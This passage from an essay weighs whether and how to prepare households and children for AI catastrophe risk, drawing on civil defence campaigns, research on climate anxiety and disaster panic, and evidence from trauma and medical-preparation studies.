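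No nuclear attack came, so nobody knows how many lives these campaigns would have saved. The campaigns do show that people may ignore advice that is expensive to follow, and that advice they find absurd can turn them against the government that gives it.

Sweden's approach is more modest. In November 2024 its civil defence agency began sending a 32-page booklet, *In Case of Crisis or War*, to more than 5 million households. It advises people to store water and food, plan how to keep warm, keep some cash and a battery radio, and learn the warning signals. It covers war, cyberattacks and extreme weather in the same calm tone, and gives readers something to do about nearly every danger. The advice has not been tested in a war, but most of the supplies would also be useful in a snowstorm.

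A similar booklet about AI would work for some of the dangers in this dispute and fail for others.

| Danger | What a household could do |
|---|---|
| A criminal clones a relative's voice | Agree on a code word, or hang up and call back |
| A cyberattack cuts off power, water and card payments | Keep water, food, cash and a battery radio |
| Someone releases an engineered disease | Stay at home, wear a mask, get vaccinated when possible |
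| People gradually lose influence to AI | Very little alone; vote and organise with others |
| A superintelligence kills everyone | Nothing once it happens; before that, only political action |

Bert the Turtle, the cartoon character in the US civil defense film *Duck and Cover*, could teach children how to avoid injury from broken glass. There is no similar advice for surviving superintelligence. A booklet that told people to store water as protection from it would be dishonest, and readers who noticed might also stop trusting the advice about cyberattacks.

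### Climate anxiety

Climate change is closer to AI in that the danger is long-term and no household can prevent it. In 2021 Caroline Hickman and colleagues surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25, 1,000 in each of ten countries including India, Nigeria, Brazil and the United States. Of these, 59% were very or extremely worried about climate change, and 45% said their feelings about it harmed their daily lives. Campaigning pieces such as *Listen to our children* (2022) gave more prominence to the finding that 56% thought humanity was doomed.

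The survey covered far more of the world than most research on anxiety. But the participants came from online panels, and they could only agree or disagree that "humanity is doomed", or decline to answer, so someone who thought disaster fairly likely had to choose the same answer as someone who thought it certain. The researchers also didn't check whether the 45% had an anxiety disorder.

Later evidence suggests that the link between climate beliefs and general distress is weak. *Disentangling Climate Worry and Psychological Distress* used a large, repeated survey of the same British households. People who thought climate disaster inevitable were only very slightly more distressed than others. Distress may also have predicted later climate beliefs better than the beliefs predicted later distress. If the same is true of AI, some clients who talk about extinction in therapy may have been depressed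 before they read about it.

The sociologist Sherry Turkle sees a parallel between AI and climate change, because in both cases people feel that something is deeply wrong but that action is futile. The parallel is weaker when it comes to action, because a person worried about the climate can insulate a house and measure the savings, while someone who stops using a chatbot cannot tell whether that made AI any safer.

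### Whether people would panic

Officials sometimes hesitate to warn the public because they fear mass panic. The sociologist Enrico Quarantelli studied disasters from the early 1950s onwards and found that panic was rare. It tended to happen only when people thought they were about to be trapped, might still escape if they were quick, and would get no help. In most fires, floods and earthquakes, people looked for their families and helped strangers.

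Lee Clarke, another sociologist, reached the same conclusion in his 2002 article *Panic: Myth or Reality?* When the World Trade Center was attacked in 2001, about 99% of the people below the floors the planes hit survived, and most left in an orderly way. But many took too long to start leaving. PauseAI's *The difficult psychology of existential risk* notes that survivors waited six minutes on average before starting down, and that about 1,000 people shut down their computers or finished other office tasks first. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to AI development, finds that people likewise tend to react with ridicule or disbelief when they first hear about extinction from AI.

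People can overreact without panicking. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, Pennsylvania's governor advised pregnant women and small children within five miles to leave. This applied to a few thousand people, but about 144,000 left after hearing contradictory statements from the company and the authorities. Most drove calmly to stay with relatives or friends. Clarke and Caron Chess later argued that officials who expect panic can make matters worse by withholding information.

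This research is good evidence against hiding a danger, but it covers disasters that people could see and that were mostly over within days. No one has studied how a population behaves during years of warnings that everyone may die. People would also have nowhere to run, so Quarantelli's conditions would hardly apply. Despair or indifference seems more likely than panicked flight.

### What preparation would consist of

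Preparing people for an AI catastrophe could include accurate information, something useful to do, limits on news, support from others and rehearsal. Some evidence from other threats supports each of these, but none appears to have been tested as preparation for an AI catastrophe.

In an article in Al Bayan, the columnist Soumaya Keynes lists features that the statistician David Spiegelhalter says make any risk more frightening, such as being new, deadly, uncontrollable and hard to understand. AI has all of them, so how much people fear it is a poor guide to how dangerous it is.

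Honest information has to include the uncertainty, and this need not destroy trust. In 2020 Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues reported five experiments with 5,780 people, who read facts such as an unemployment figure with or without a mention of uncertainty. A numerical range reduced trust only slightly, while a vague statement that the figure was uncertain reduced it more. But those ranges were narrow, and nobody knows how people would react to an official leaflet that put the chance of catastrophe between 0.01% and 99.9%.

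The tetanus experiment showed that practical instructions help people act on a warning. Action may also protect against despair. Sarah Schwartz and colleagues studied 284 young American adults and found that climate anxiety was associated with symptoms of depression mainly in those who took no part in collective action. But this was a single survey, and people who are already depressed may be less able to join a group. The mother in New Hampshire uses an app to call her elected representatives about AI rules. PauseAI, which has an interest in recruiting people, recommends letters, protests and donations as an answer to hopelessness.

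**Limits on news.** After the Boston Marathon bombing in 2013, Alison Holman and colleagues surveyed 4,675 Americans. People who followed the coverage for six or more hours a day in the week after the bombing reported more acute stress than people who had been at or near the explosions. The coverage probably upset people, and upset people probably watched more of it. Justin Matthews, one of the therapists CBS News interviewed, distinguishes between reading about AI out of interest and reading to quiet a fear. Reading to quiet a fear can become a compulsion, because each article brings a new worry to check. But someone who avoids all news about AI will also miss a warning they could act on.

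**Support.** A lack of social support was one of the strongest predictors of post-traumatic stress disorder in a 2000 review of 77 trauma studies by Chris Brewin and colleagues. But organised help doesn't always benefit people. In a British trial with 133 burn patients, 26% of those who talked through the accident in a single session had the disorder 13 months later, compared with 9% of those who didn't have the session. The patients who had the session were worse affected at the start, but later reviews also found no benefit from such sessions.

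Support can also go wrong when everyone in a group shares the same fear. In *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried*, Zvi Mowshowitz recalls people who wrecked their plans because their friends were sure the end was near. He thinks doom is very likely, but he still advises saving for retirement and having children, because a normal future may still come and living as if there were no tomorrow soon stops being fun. Jo warns that people anxious about AI may turn to an AI chatbot for comfort and withdraw from other people.

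Rehearsing for a disaster works best when people know what they will have to do. In the Japanese city of Kamaishi, schoolchildren had practised running to high ground, and nearly all of the city's roughly 3,000 pupils survived the 2011 tsunami. A family could practise checking a suspicious phone call or spending a weekend without electricity or the internet, but it could not rehearse the arrival of a superintelligence, because nobody knows what that would look like.

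Some people will also need treatment. Jo lists cognitive behavioural therapy, acceptance-based therapy and education about AI among the options, but says researchers have yet to establish how well AI anxiety responds. Jo also wants clinicians to judge whether a patient's fear is out of proportion to the real threat. This is difficult because leading researchers disagree so widely about the threat that a therapist has no good basis for telling a client that 10% is too high. A therapist can more easily establish whether the client is sleeping, working and seeing friends, and a person can need help with these even if the fear is justified.

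### Whether adults should be prepared

One argument for preparing people is that they are entitled to know about a risk others are imposing on them. *Race Against the Machine*, a psychologist's appeal to take the warnings seriously, stresses that the heads of major AI companies acknowledge an existential threat and intend to build superintelligence anyway. A surgeon who expected even a 1% chance of killing a patient would have to tell the patient before operating. The patient could then refuse, but the public can refuse only by acting together, which requires people to know about the risk.

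People can have a right to know about a risk without being obliged to hear about it. Most people at risk of inheriting Huntington's disease, an incurable brain disorder, choose not to take the test that would tell them whether they have inherited it. Mowshowitz applies the same idea to conversations about AI, using the example of a dying grandmother. If she asked him whether there was a heaven, he would not lie, but he would not raise the subject himself. A government can respect people's choice by publishing its assessment for anyone who wants it and sending every household only the advice that people can use.

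People who are unprepared may also cope worse. A 2016 review combined 105 trials of psychological preparation for surgery, such as telling patients what they would feel and teaching them how to relax. The prepared patients went home about half a day earlier on average, and may have had less pain and distress, though many of the trials were of poor quality. But these patients knew what was going to happen and when, so the review is much stronger evidence for preparing people for a blackout than for preparing them for extinction.

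The main argument against preparing people is that it may distress them without offering a remedy. Research on Huntington's disease partly answers this. In a Canadian study published in 1992, people who learned that they probably had the gene were less depressed a year later than people who got no clear result or chose not to find out. Bad news seems to have been easier to live with than uncertainty. But the finding may not apply to AI, because nobody can tell people with certainty what will happen.

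The danger may also never appear. Suppose a leaflet about extinction reached 5 million people and left one in 200 badly anxious for a month. That would be 25,000 months of distress, all for nothing if superintelligence turned out to be impossible or harmless. A leaflet about power cuts might frighten just as many people, but some of them would probably find it useful within a few years.

Tens of millions of people have already read that AI may kill them, so refusing to prepare people would not spare them the fear. If the authorities said nothing, people would be left with whatever they next saw on social media. Calm, accurate information might reduce distress for those who are already worried, even if it would be unkind to press it on those who are not.

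Some critics fear that people will get used to a danger that should be prevented. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) contrasts widespread belief in the danger with the largest AI safety protest up to February 2026, a march of about 300 people in London. The small turnout does not show that people had grown used to the danger, since many may not have taken it seriously or known about the march.

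*The Paradox of Doom* (2025) gives an economic version of the worry, which is that people who expect humanity to end have less reason to invest in the future. If the chance of extinction is 1% a year, there is a 0.99<sup>30</sup> = 74% chance that anyone will be alive to receive a benefit due in 30 years. At 5% a year, the chance is 21%. Acknowledging the risk could therefore make people less willing to pay for anything with distant benefits, including prevention. The model is theoretical and doesn't measure how frightened people behave. People may also care more about the next ten years than it allows for, and prevention would benefit them within that time if the danger is close.

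*Protect and Survive*, which advised people on living through a nuclear war, had the opposite effect to the one these critics fear. It helped to provoke a movement against nuclear weapons. Much may depend on who prepares people. People would have good reason to be angry if an AI company taught them breathing exercises while it raced to build superintelligence.

### Why children are different

The argument that people have a right to know is much weaker for children. They can't vote or choose where they live, and a seven-year-old can't distinguish a 5% chance from a certainty. They also look to adults to know how frightened to be.

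Mowshowitz would not hide the danger from his own children, just as he would not hide the risk of nuclear war. But he thinks telling them they may not get to grow up would distress them without helping them. Research on families with a seriously ill parent supports answering children's questions honestly. In a small Israeli study from 1985, children who had been told that a parent was dying were less anxious than those who had not. But those children could already see that something was wrong at home, whereas a child who has never heard of superintelligence has no worries about it to relieve.

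Rehearsing for a catastrophe needs particular care because it may distress people. Mai ElSherief and colleagues compared social media posts from 114 American school communities before and after mass-shooting drills. In the 90 days after the drills, signs of depression rose by 39% and signs of stress and anxiety by 42%. The study was a partnership with Everytown, which campaigns for gun control, and posts by parents and teachers are an indirect measure of how children feel. Shooting drills at least teach children where to hide, whereas a drill for extinction by AI would carry the same risk of distress without teaching anything useful.

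If a young child asks whether AI will kill everyone, a parent can truthfully answer that some experts worry about it, others think it very unlikely, and many people are working to keep AI safe. A 16-year-old may want estimates of the risk and the reasons people disagree, and can write to a politician or join a campaign. Both can learn to hang up and call back when a familiar voice asks for money, in case AI is imitating the voice.
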